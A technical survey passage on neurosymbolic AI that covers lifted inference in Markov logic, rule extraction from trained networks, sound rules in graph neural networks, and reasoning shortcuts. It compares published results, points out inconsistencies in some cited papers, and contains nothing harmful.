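Lifted inference avoids much of this computation by treating people as interchangeable when nothing distinguishes them. Suppose we know nothing about a group of 100 people, and the only formula is that friends of smokers smoke. There are 100 smoking atoms and 10,000 friendship atoms, so there are 2^10,100 worlds. Lifted inference can group these worlds by the number of people who smoke, because it doesn't matter which people they are.

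Let k of n people smoke. There are k(n − k) ordered pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker. For each of them, friendship breaks the rule and its absence does not, so the pair contributes a factor of 1 + e^w to the total. Every other pair satisfies the rule either way and contributes 2e^w. With C(n,k) ways to choose the smokers, the normalising sum is

Z = Σₖ C(n,k) (1 + e^w)^(k(n−k)) (2e^w)^(n² − k(n−k))

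For 100 people this has 101 terms, which a computer can add up instantly.

The formula also shows that, in Markov logic, weights learned in a small group may be badly wrong for a large one. With a weight of 1.1 and two people, the probability that both smoke or neither does is 0.60. With 100 people, it is almost certain that everybody smokes or nobody does, because about half of all possible friendships exist by default and each person is influenced by dozens of friends. A negative weight on friendship would weaken the effect, but the right value depends on the size of the group. A compiled network avoids this problem if it averages over friends instead of summing over them.

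Lifted inference depends on the number of variables in a formula, not the number of atoms. *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2013) showed that any Markov logic network with at most two variables per formula allows inference in time polynomial in the number of individuals. The friendship rule has three atoms but only two variables, so lifted inference can handle it, although NMP can't.

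Transitivity has three variables, and Beame and colleagues proved that the same guarantee does not extend to all three-variable formulas, unless certain counting problems are much easier than researchers believe. This leaves open which particular formulas are hard. *Quantified Markov Logic Networks* (2018) reports that only a few very restricted cases with transitivity were known to be tractable.

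More recent work has added some of these cases. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, proved that inference stays polynomial if one relation must be a total order, such as *older*. A total order is transitive, so a model can now include the rule that older smokers influence younger people. With two independent orders, the problem becomes hard again. The result doesn't help with friendship, which is mutual and so can't be a total order.

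*Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2026) stresses that the guarantees hold only for a fixed set of formulas. If the formulas are part of the input, the problem is #P-complete even when they use only two variables.

The other limit concerns facts about pairs of people. Facts about single people, such as who smokes, leave the problem polynomial, but a list of friendships makes it harder because it can make every person different from every other. Beame and colleagues mention an exception for tables of facts with a simple enough structure (a bounded Boolean rank). *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (2025) covers another, where the graph of known pairs is close to a tree. Real friendship networks may well satisfy neither condition, because they are full of triangles and larger groups.

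### Networks from random walks

Kaur and colleagues compared a compiled network with Markov logic learners on the same data. Their program finds its own rules by random walks through the database schema, moving from one type of object to another along the relations between them. In a film database, one walk gives this rule:

```
worked_under(P1,P2) :- acted_in(P1,M), directed(P2,M).
```

Each fact has an input unit, and each grounding has an AND unit. If leo acted in two films by marty, the rule has two groundings for this pair. For each rule, another unit averages its groundings, and the output unit combines the rules. All connections from facts to groundings of the same rule share a weight, and each rule has a separate weight on its connection to the output.

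The program used 80 to 200 walks for four of the data sets and 2,500 for the university data. The larger sets had too many groundings to include them all, so the program sampled them. The baselines were MLN-Boost, RDN-Boost, a relational restricted Boltzmann machine that records whether each walk has any grounding (RRBM-E), and a neural network trained on the same kind of table as CILP++. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores about a third.

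| Data set | MLN-Boost | RDN-Boost | RRBM-E | Network on a table | Kaur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (who advises whom) | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| Films (who worked under whom) | 0.839 | 0.863 | 1.000 | 0.536 | 0.951 |
| Citations (same venue) | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.948 | 0.658 | 0.899 |
| Molecules (which atom belongs to which) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
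| Sports (which team plays what) | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.634 | 0.499 | 0.668 |

The compiled network beat MLN-Boost clearly on films and citations and narrowly on sports, but did slightly worse on the other two data sets. Only the gap on citations is larger than the spread across the five test folds. Kaur and colleagues conclude that relational data need a relational network, and the weak results of the network on a table support this. But RRBM-E also turns the walks into a fixed list of features, and it beat the compiled network on four of the five data sets. The choice of features may therefore matter more than the network's relational structure.

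They also gave their network and an LRNN the same 3 to 11 rules per data set, found by the rule learner Progol. On the citation data, the LRNN scored 0.356 and their network 0.943. They suggest the LRNN had too few rules, but their network had the same four. The LRNN's score is so close to guessing that it looks more like failed training than a limit of the method. On the university data, their network had the better precision-recall score (0.910 against 0.826), but the LRNN had the higher AUC (0.923 against 0.700).

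All these tasks involve predicting one relation from facts about the others, which is what compiled networks are built to do. The results show that a compiled network can compete with Markov logic learners on such tasks. No task required a joint distribution, so the results can't show how much a compiled network loses by not having one.

### Keeping the distribution and dropping the rules

Marra and Kuželka (2020) made the opposite choice in *Neural Markov Logic Networks*, keeping the joint distribution of Markov logic but replacing the written formulas with a neural network. Its inputs are fragments, each made up of a small set of k individuals and all the atoms that mention only them.

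For anna and bob, a fragment of size two contains four friendship atoms and two smoking atoms. If the only true atoms are friend(anna,bob) and smokes(anna), the network receives the list (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). It also receives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), the same fragment with the two people in reverse order, and the model adds the two outputs so that the order makes no difference. The score Φ of a world is the average over all its fragments of size k, and its probability is

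P(world) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ βᵢ Φᵢ(world) )

where each Φᵢ comes from its own neural network and has a trained weight βᵢ. Since a network sees all the atoms of a fragment at once, the two-literal limit doesn't apply. Fragments of size two are enough for the friendship rule and for the strangers, and fragments of size three for transitivity. Marra and Kuželka prove that fragments of size k can express any Markov logic network whose formulas have at most k variables and no existential quantifiers.

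The computation also becomes heavy again. For 1,000 people there are about 166 million fragments of size three, each with six orderings, so the network must process almost a billion inputs. Inference again uses Gibbs sampling, which Marra and Kuželka speed up by running independent parts in parallel on a GPU. They can't use MC-SAT because it needs explicit rules. They also flip a small share of the training atoms at random to keep the model from learning strict rules that would trap the sampler.

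The model was tested on three small knowledge bases, about nations, kinship and medical terms, and compared with neural theorem provers, which search for proofs with learned rules. The score is again the average of 1/rank for the correct answer.

| Model | Nations | Kinship | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three neural theorem provers | 0.709 | 0.764 | 0.857 |
| Fragments of size three, no embeddings | 0.813 | 0.820 | 0.502 |
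| Fragments of size two, with embeddings | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.924 |

On two much larger knowledge bases, the model classified 74.4% and 84.7% of statements correctly, compared with 88.9% and 89.0% for a specialised embedding method.

The joint distribution also allows the model to generate new examples, which a compiled classifier can't do. Marra and Kuželka trained it on 1,073 small molecules and used it to generate others, rejecting any that broke basic chemical rules. Of 100 generated molecules that were not in the training data, 83 appeared in the chemical database ChemSpider. They also tried ordinary Markov logic on this task "with absolutely no success", and suspect that it would need too many rules.

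On a small data set about smokers, the model learned three regularities without any rules from the user: friendship is mutual, a friend of at least two smokers also smokes, and two smokers with a friend in common are friends. These statements describe the new facts to which the trained model gave a high probability. They are not written anywhere in the model, whose neural network has 30 unnamed hidden units. A user can add first-order rules alongside the network, and those remain readable, but what the network itself learns is not expressed as rules.

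## Reading rules back out of a trained network

KBANN's promoter network started from the rule that a promoter needs both *contact* and *conformation*. When Towell and Shavlik examined the network after training, they found that it no longer used *conformation*. Explaining its decisions with the original rules would therefore have wrongly included *conformation* as a reason.

The weak links that KBANN adds between layers can make the original rules wrong in a less obvious way. In the *at_risk* rule from earlier, z is 2 when all the conditions hold. If training gives 21 extra links a weight of −0.1 each, and all their inputs are on, z falls to −0.1 and the output drops below 0.5, though no single link looks important. Every promoter example switches on 57 inputs at once, and the network has about 3,000 links, so a reader can't rule out such combinations by looking at the weights. Rule extraction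 is meant to solve this problem by deriving new rules from the trained network.

### Six steps from weights to rules

The most direct method, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, examines one unit at a time. It looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on regardless of the other inputs, and writes each set as a rule. A unit with k inputs has 2ᵏ possible sets to check, so in practice the search has to stop early. The rules also tend to be repetitive. For one example unit, SUBSET returned four rules that together mean "at least three of the four conditions B, C, D and not E are true".

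Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for such counts directly. Besides stable unit meanings, it assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. It has six steps:

1. For each hidden and output unit, group the inputs that have similar weights. The program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
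3. Remove groups that can never change whether the unit is on, and groups that make no difference for any training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that the outputs stay close to 0 or 1.
5. Write each unit as a rule that adds up weighted conditions and compares the sum with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the sum with conditions of the form "at least M of these N". If this would take more than five rules, keep the sum.

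Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the third step with a unit that has a threshold of 10.9, three inputs of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2, which is above it. The light inputs therefore never change whether the unit reaches its threshold, and the rule becomes "at least two of the three heavy inputs".

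Lighter inputs can matter, however, as in an example from Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Their unit Z has a bias of 10, which here means a threshold that the sum must exceed. Inputs B, C and E have weights of about 6.1, and inputs A, D, F and G have weights of about 3.2. With these averages, there are five combinations near the threshold:

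| Inputs that are on | Sum | Is Z on? |
|---|---|---|
| Two of B, C, E | 12.2 | yes |
| One of B, C, E and two of A, D, F, G | 12.5 | yes |
| One of B, C, E and one of A, D, F, G | 9.3 | no |
| All of A, D, F, G | 12.8 | yes |
| Three of A, D, F, G | 9.6 | no |

The sixth step turns the sum into three rules:

```
Z :- 2 of {B, C, E}.
Z :- 1 of {B, C, E}, 2 of {A, D, F, G}.
Z :- A, D, F, G.
```

Ordinary rules without counting would need 3 lines for the first of these, 18 for the second and 1 for the third, or 22 in total.

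The three rules are not quite equivalent to the original unit. Before averaging, the lighter weights are 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The largest three add up to 10.1, which is enough to switch Z on without the fourth, but under the rules it would be off. The rules and the unit disagree on only this one of the 128 combinations of the seven inputs. The unit's output in this case is 0.52, so the assumption that units are clearly on or off fails here too.

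### How closely the rules follow the network

Fidelity measures how often the extracted rules give the same answer as the network. Towell and Shavlik measured it on the training examples of their two DNA tasks:

| Task | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
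| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The promoter figures for MofN are slightly inconsistent, because the overall rate can't exceed both of the others.)

The last column shows that when the promoter network makes a mistake, the MofN rules usually give the correct answer. This is good for accuracy, but because the rules usually don't reproduce the network's mistakes, they are less useful for explaining why it made them.

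On new promoter examples, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the network. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET, the symbolic rule reviser EITHER, and C4.5, which learns a decision tree and converts it to rules. On splice junctions, SUBSET's rules were much less accurate than the rest, while MofN, C4.5 and the network were statistically indistinguishable. EITHER could not be tested there because the splice-junction rules contain negation. The evidence that MofN is more accurate than purely symbolic methods therefore comes from one data set of 106 examples.

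In some tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik think this happens because extraction removes small weights that only fit chance patterns in the training data. When they changed the training method to reduce such overfitting, the promoter networks improved and the rules were no longer more accurate.

MofN also produces far fewer rules than SUBSET, which extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. The MofN rule sets have fewer rules than the original sets and about as many conditions. The published MofN set for promoters has nine rules, down from 14 in the original.

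Some of the nine rules are easy to read. The first now requires a promoter to have a minus-35 region and a minus-10 region, and no longer includes *conformation*. One minus-10 rule requires two of three particular letters and excludes sequences with certain others. Other rules remain weighted sums. One minus-35 rule adds 4.0 for each match with one pattern and 1.5 for each match with a second, subtracts 1.5 for each match with a third, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far more comprehensible than the network.

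Towell and Shavlik also tested MofN on two artificial problems whose correct rules they knew. Both involve 432 figures with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. They damaged the correct rules, compiled the damaged version, and trained the network on more and more examples until it classified all the figures correctly. For the first problem, which has four simple rules, MofN recovered exactly the original rules after four of five kinds of damage. After the fifth, it added some useless conditions. The second problem depends on whether exactly two of six conditions hold. After 7 of 15 kinds of damage, the network failed to fit the training data, a failure that extraction can't correct. Whenever MofN's rules classified all the figures correctly, they were the right rules.

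MofN works best when the weights already form groups, as they do in a network that KBANN has just built. Towell and Shavlik say that randomly configured networks violate MofN's assumptions. Towell and colleagues partly got around this when they added hidden units with random initial weights to the splice-junction network. Each unit received input from only 20 neighbouring DNA letters and was named after that stretch. They sometimes had to steepen the sigmoid to push these units towards 0 or 1. The resulting rules had at most six conditions and were fairly stable: 14 of the 20 conditions in one run reappeared in at least six of the other nine runs.

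### Keeping units close to AND and OR

Towell and colleagues also proposed rounding the weights periodically during training, so that the network would stay readable throughout. In a related approach, Logical Neural Networks let the weights take any value that keeps a unit recognisable as AND or OR. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) uses these networks to learn first-order rules.

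The user chooses a number α between ½ and 1. Values of at least α count as true, and values of at most 1 − α count as false. An AND unit with inputs x₁, …, xₖ computes

β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₖ(1 − xₖ)

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Each input lowers the output according to how far it falls short of 1. Training can change β and the weights, but only within these limits:

- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every input
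- β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every input
- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₖ) ≥ α

The second condition requires the output to be false when one input is barely false and all the others are fully true. The third requires the output to be true when every input is barely true. An OR unit applies the same formula to the negated inputs and negates the result. Sen and colleagues compute the weights from other numbers in a way that always satisfies the limits, and ordinary backpropagation can then train those numbers.

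One of their trained units determines when an agent on a grid should go south. It combines "the target is to the south" with "there is no obstacle immediately to the south", and has β = 1.791, weights of 2.239 and 2.322, and α = 0.8. If both inputs are 0.8, the output is 1.791 − 0.2 × 4.561 = 0.88, which counts as true. If either input is 0.2 and the other is 1, the output is 0. The weights therefore determine how the unit treats values between 0.2 and 0.8, but they can't change the rule.

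The limits also imply that every weight in an AND unit is above zero, so a condition can't drop out of a rule as *conformation* did in KBANN. But they restrict the length of rules. With α = 0.8, no weights satisfy all the limits when a rule has more than three conditions. Longer rules need a higher α, which means inputs must be closer to 0 or 1 to count as false or true.

The user supplies a template that leaves some predicates open, and training selects them. On the grid, each of the two conditions had eight candidates. The system learned almost perfect rules from 20 training grids, while NeuralLP, an earlier rule learner that multiplies truth values, needed many more. Sen and colleagues also predicted missing facts in four knowledge bases. The score is again the average of 1/rank:

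| Knowledge base | Best other rule learner | Sen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.703 | 0.819 |
| Medical terms | 0.801 | 0.900 |
| Words (WN18RR) | 0.455 | 0.473 |
| General facts (FB15k-237) | 0.288 | 0.307 |

These scores are weak evidence of whether the limits are useful. For this task, the system treats every chain of relations as a ready-made candidate and learns a weighted mixture of them. The weights only have to be non-negative, so the unit that forms the mixture need not behave like AND or OR.

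The learned rules are easy to read, and some are plainly odd. One rule is that people speak the language of their country of nationality. An odder one uses the place where a crew member got married to predict where the film was released. This second rule may well improve predictions, but a reader can see that it describes a coincidence in the data.

### Rounding until the network is a formula

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, rounds the weights until the network is a logical formula. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. After training, every weight must be −1, 0 or 1, and every bias a whole number. A unit with p positive and n negative weights is an AND if its bias is 1 − p and an OR if its bias is n. Both negate the inputs with negative weights.

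The *at_risk* rule has two positive conditions and one negated one, so its unit computes

smokes + older − exercises − 1

This is 1 if all three conditions hold and, after the cut-off, 0 if any of them fails. Unlike the outputs of KBANN's unit for this rule, these values are exact, so no errors build up from layer to layer. For inputs between 0 and 1, the unit follows Łukasiewicz logic, in which "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

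Some rounded units are neither AND nor OR. For example, a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is on when at least two of its three inputs are on. MofN could express this condition in one line. Leandro's method instead splits such units into smaller ones with two inputs each and keeps the closest match, which may be approximate.

The main difficulty is that rounding can destroy what the network has learned. Leandro compared three training methods on six small data sets, with ten trials each. The mean accuracies lay between 47% and 71%. One method gave the same answer for every example on five of the six data sets. Only one published formula needed no approximation:

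not (body_shape or jacket_colour)

The formula comes from a single trial on another problem in the same artificial series that Towell and Shavlik used. It classified 97.2% of the test examples correctly, whereas the mean for that training method on that problem was 71.4%. The formula is also less clear than it looks, because the data have a separate input for each shape and colour, and readers can't tell from it which ones it refers to.

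Leandro also presents a formula for diagnosing heart disease that uses five of 22 features and reaches 85% accuracy on test patients. This conflicts with the paper's table, which reports 60.0% accuracy for the same training method in every trial on these data. The paper shows that very small networks can be read exactly, but it does not yet show that training reliably produces networks that can be read this way.

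### Sound rules in graph networks

Relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs) have a separate weight matrix for each relation, shared by all edges of that relation. They are similar to the GCN template described earlier, with one rule per relation. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues asked whether trained R-GCNs contain any sound rules. A rule is *sound* for a network if, for every possible data set, the network predicts everything that the rule derives. Fidelity only measures agreement on tested examples.

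Researchers took existing collections of facts and added all the consequences of simple rules, such as "if R(x,y), then S(x,y)". R-GCNs learned these data very well, with 99.66% accuracy in one case. But after ordinary training, no rule was sound for any of the networks, including the rules that had generated the data.

The proof works by constructing a counterexample. Suppose a network predicts that a person smokes if

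3 × (number of friends who smoke) − 0.1 × (number of friends who exercise)

is at least 1. One smoking friend gives 3, so the network seems to follow the rule that friends of smokers smoke. Adding 21 friends who exercise lowers the sum to 0.9, and the prediction disappears although the rule still applies. Because the network adds up its neighbours without limit, a small negative influence can defeat any rule if enough neighbours have it. Morris and colleagues found such an influence on every output of every normally trained network.

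The network may still follow the rule in every case that matters if nobody in the real data has 21 friends who exercise. Morris and colleagues see the result as a reason to doubt that accuracy shows what a network has learned, and suggest looser definitions of soundness as future work.

Sound rules become possible if all weights are non-negative. Adding facts can then never lower an output, so soundness is easy to check. To test the rule that anyone with a friend who smokes also smokes, one gives the network only the facts friend(a,b) and smokes(b) and checks whether it predicts smokes(a). One then repeats the test with a and b as the same person. If the network predicts smokes(a) both times, the rule is sound, because any larger data set that satisfies the rule's body only adds facts, which can't lower the output.

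To train such a network, Morris and colleagues set negative weights to zero after every step. On data generated from rules without exceptions, this cost almost no accuracy and often improved it. All the generating rules were sound on two of the six data sets, and between 52% and 98% of them on the others. The restriction did much more harm when some of the generating rules contained a negated condition. The researchers also tried setting only the smallest weights to zero, until a chosen share of the outputs could no longer fall when facts were added:

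| Training on mixed rules | Accuracy | Sound rules among those without negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 25% of outputs | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% of outputs | 69.6% | 30% |
| All weights non-negative | 66.9% | 52% |

In these networks, each node adds up the values of its neighbours. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) extends the soundness check to networks that pass their results to a separate function that scores possible links.

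Networks that average their neighbours are harder to describe with rules, even when all weights are non-negative. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, prove that simple rules can be sound for these networks only if they use almost no information about neighbours. Suppose the rule "anyone with a friend who smokes also smokes" is sound. The network must then predict smoking for someone with one smoking friend among m friends, however large m is. As m grows, the average approaches that of a person whose friends are all non-smokers, so the network must predict smoking for that person too. The rule then reduces to "anyone with a friend smokes". In one test on data generated by symmetry rules, an averaging network reached 100% accuracy but had almost no sound rules. A network that adds up its neighbours had also reached 100% on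 such data, and all the generating rules were sound for it.

Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for each prediction. The rule describes the surroundings of the individual that the prediction is about and limits how many neighbours it may have, so that extra neighbours can't dilute the average. On an artificial data set about universities, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Simpler rules were enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

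Some of the simpler rules exposed serious faults. One averaging network had learned that everything is a publication, probably because publications in the data have no incoming links, and a network without negative weights can't count an incoming link as evidence against being a publication. On another data set, the networks had learned an average of 29 such rules with no conditions, which were not apparent from the accuracy figures.

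### Behaviour and internal computation

As noted earlier, extracted rules may not describe a network's internal computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* sets a higher standard. Researchers must divide a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by intervening in the computation. Extraction methods differ in how far their rules fall short of this standard.

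The objection applies fully to the rules that Morris and colleagues check. Soundness is a mathematical guarantee about a network's predictions, but the test only compares inputs with outputs, so two networks with different hidden layers can have the same sound rules. The rules may also cover only some of the predictions.

MofN writes a rule for each hidden unit, so its rules describe intermediate steps, but these are the steps of a simplified network with averaged weights, fewer links and retrained biases. Towell and Shavlik compared only the final answers of the extracted rules and the original network. A stronger test would replace one hidden unit at a time with its extracted rule and check whether the original network still gives the same output.

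The objection mostly fails for the AND and OR units in Logical Neural Networks. If a unit's inputs are clearly true or false, the limits on the weights guarantee that its output is too, so the next unit also receives clearly true or false inputs. The rule therefore describes what happens at every step. For inputs in the middle range, a reader also needs the weights. The guarantee also doesn't cover the mixtures that Sen and colleagues used for the knowledge bases.

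It fails completely for a Łukasiewicz network whose units are all exactly ANDs or ORs, because the formula and the network are then the same computation. Part of that computation may still be redundant. In Leandro's one exact example, the network computes "body_shape or jacket_colour" twice and joins the two copies with an AND, which changes nothing. The published formula omits this step.

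## Whether named units keep their meaning

Extracted rules are readable because their conditions have names. If the unit called *smokes* computes something other than whether a person smokes, a rule about *smokes* misleads its reader, however well it matches the network. The case for transparency therefore depends on each named unit computing the predicate it is named after.

Input units keep their meaning. If a database records that bob smokes, the program sets smokes(bob) to 1, and training can't change what that number stands for. Output units are trained to match recorded answers, so they keep their meaning to the extent that the network is accurate, which anyone can measure on new examples. Neither the database nor the recorded answers fix the meaning of hidden units. The training data contain no target value for *contact* in the promoter network or for *gr1* in the toxicity template,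 and the loss depends on these units only through their effect on the final answer.

### Knowledge in the starting weights

KBANN's hidden units start with the right meaning because their initial weights implement the rules, and MofN relies on that meaning surviving training. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found the meanings usually "quite stable", but they also cite Sutton, who suggested in 1986 that this may not hold in general. Stability is plausible when the rules are roughly right and training has little to correct, but KBANN is meant to correct wrong rules, and stability is less plausible then.

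d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, are more doubtful. They warn that knowledge written into the initial weights may simply disappear as training continues. One would hope that training preserves useful knowledge, but no theorem guarantees it. They distinguish four ways for a network to encode logic:

| Kind of encoding | How the knowledge gets in | Example | What holds after training |
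|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A program sets the weights | KBANN, CILP | Nothing for certain; the proof covers only the untrained network |
| Equivalence | Every network of some class matches a set of formulas | Hopfield networks and penalty logic | The network still matches some set of formulas, but perhaps a different one |
| Soft | The loss penalises outputs that break the rules | Fuzzy or probabilistic rules in the loss | Outputs tend to obey the rules, with compromises where the data disagree |
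| Hard | The architecture enforces a rule for all weights | An output layer that selects exactly one category | The rule always holds |

The equivalence in the second row resembles Markov logic. Penalty logic assigns a penalty for violating each formula, and the preferred worlds are those with the lowest total penalty. A Hopfield network, whose units influence each other until they settle, has an energy that matches this total. Any change to the weights therefore produces another set of formulas, which people can read if someone can work out the translation.

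Compiled networks combine two of these kinds of encoding. KBANN's initial weights are a strong encoding. Weight sharing works like a hard one, because two people with identical facts and surroundings get the same output whatever the weights are, but it doesn't fix what a unit means. Similarly, the weight limits in Logical Neural Networks keep an AND unit an AND, but if its inputs are hidden units, the limits don't determine which concepts it combines.

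What a network encodes depends on how we choose to read its states. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The unit computes AND if 1 means true, but OR if 0 means true. An *encoding map* is a rule for reading a network's states as statements in logic, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that if we can choose any map, any network encodes any set of formulas. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, if we can match the wall's states to the program's states however we like.

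In a compiled network, the data restrict which meanings can be mapped to input and output units. d'Avila Garcez and Odense leave hidden units out of this mapping because designers usually add them for computing power, without intending them to mean anything. Compilers are unusual in naming hidden units, but the names have no effect on training.

### Two groups that can trade names

The toxicity template shows that some names are arbitrary even in a perfectly trained network. Its prediction comes from one rule about the hidden groups *gr1* and *gr2*:

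```
toxic :- gr1(A), bond(A,B), gr2(B).
```

Suppose training produces these memberships:

| Element | gr1 | gr2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hydrogen | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each bond in a water molecule gives two groundings, one in each direction. If AND is computed as the minimum, the grounding with oxygen as A has the value min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8, and the one with hydrogen as A has min(0.1, 0.2) = 0.1. Exchanging the two columns swaps these two values. The maximum over all groundings is still 0.8 and the average is still 0.45, so the prediction is the same.

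This works for every molecule and every set of weights, because each grounding has a mirror image and the aggregation ignores order. The two versions have the same loss on any data set, so data can't determine which group should have which name. That depends on the random initial weights, so the meaning of *gr1* could change when training is restarted. In the larger template from Šourek and colleagues' experiments, the names of the three atom groups and two bond groups can be arranged in 3! × 2! = 12 ways, all with identical predictions if the rule weights move along with the groups.

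The names *gr1* and *gr2* promise nothing, so a reader loses little. The problem is worse when the hidden predicate has a name from the domain. Suppose smokes(bob) is a hidden sigmoid unit that takes age and occupation as inputs and feeds cancer(bob) with weight 4 and bias −3. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the sign of every weight and bias into smokes(bob) changes its output from, say, 0.9 to 0.1. If the outgoing weight becomes −4 and the bias of cancer(bob) becomes 1, the sum for cancer(bob) doesn't change:

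4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6 = −4 × 0.1 + 1

A unit called *smokes* can therefore output a low value for exactly the people who probably smoke, while the network predicts cancer just as well. KBANN's large positive starting weights make this reversal unlikely, but random starting weights can lead to either version.

A hidden group can still carry information that doesn't depend on its name. Šourek and colleagues treated each atom type's memberships in the three groups as coordinates and plotted them for the Mutagenesis data. Most types of nitrogen were in one corner and most types of carbon in another, and halogens such as chlorine and bromine were close together. The network had received no information about which types were the same element. Exchanging the names of the groups would not change the distances between the points, so this interpretation would still hold. But a person has to discover the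 pattern after training, as with any neural network.

### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Researchers have studied the same problem in systems where a neural network turns an image into named concepts, and fixed rules then derive a decision from them. A *reasoning shortcut* is a solution that produces the right decisions from concepts that don't have their intended meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a self-driving car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The car correctly stops when a pedestrian steps onto the road, but its explanation is that the light is red.

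The network can make every decision correctly while translating situations incorrectly. There are four real situations: neither hazard, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The car must stop in all but the first. The network could translate each situation into any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible translations. To get every decision right, it must translate "neither" correctly, but it can translate each of the three stopping situations into any of those three. That leaves 3³ = 27 translations, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. More images would not rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 translations agree with every recorded decision.

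Weight sharing removes many shortcuts, but not necessarily all. In the earlier example, two people are strangers exactly when only one of them smokes. Suppose the data record who are strangers, and a network has to infer who smokes from other information. If it reads each pair as a whole, 16 of the 256 translations fit, as Marconato and colleagues calculate for the same pattern with two bits. If it applies one shared function to each person separately, as a compiled network would, only two fit, the correct one and one that swaps smokers and non-smokers throughout.

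### When accurate labels imply correct concepts

Marconato and colleagues describe several conditions under which accurate labels guarantee correct concepts. They assume that the input reveals the true concepts and that the concepts determine the label through the given rules.

The simplest condition that guarantees the right concepts is that each label follows from only one combination of them. For example, if C₁ and C₂ are each 0 or 1, the label 2C₁ + C₂ has a different value for each combination, so a network that always predicts the label correctly must have the right concepts. The label "C₁ or C₂" is 1 for three of the four combinations, so a network can predict it correctly with the wrong concepts. Without this condition, a network that can learn any function can fit even infinite data with the wrong concepts.

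A weaker condition covers only the translations that the network could learn. If the correct translation is the only one of these that gives the right label for every combination in the training data, any network with the best possible fit has the right concepts. This theorem also requires that the rule layer never produce as confident a label for a mixture of two combinations with different labels as it would for the better of the two alone. Probabilistic logic meets this requirement, but whether fuzzy logic does depends on the choice of operators.

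Wang, Tsamoura and Roth give a simpler test for networks that apply one shared function to k objects. The test assigns all k objects the same concept value and computes the label. If different values always give different labels, the concept error approaches zero as the label error does, at worst in proportion to the k-th root of the label error. With two objects, a label error of 1% would still allow a concept error on the order of 10%. The strangers example fails this test because two smokers and two non-smokers both count as "not strangers". A label that records how many of the two smoke would pass.

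The result also depends on which combinations occur in the data. Adding two digits passes the test, but *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) uses a version with only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three translations fit these sums: the correct one, one that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. One more example, 2 + 2 = 4, would rule out both errors.

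### Symmetries in the rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its smallest example, four outputs n₀ to n₃ stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once, and the rules are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight assignments satisfy these conditions. If a label fixes n₁ = 1, then n₂ must be 2, and two assignments remain because n₀ and n₃ can be 0 and 3 in either order. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if outputs may share a digit, but in that case 16 assignments satisfy the rules before any label is added.) A second label, for n₀, determines n₃ as well, so two labels are enough for the four concepts.

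One check is to swap two concepts and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that the meanings can be unique only if every such swap breaks a rule, but that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose a template has three hidden shifts, *early*, *late* and *night*, and the rules require only that early comes before late, late before night, and night before early. Swapping any two reverses the order and breaks the rules, but moving all three names one place along the cycle satisfies every rule, so the meanings are not unique.

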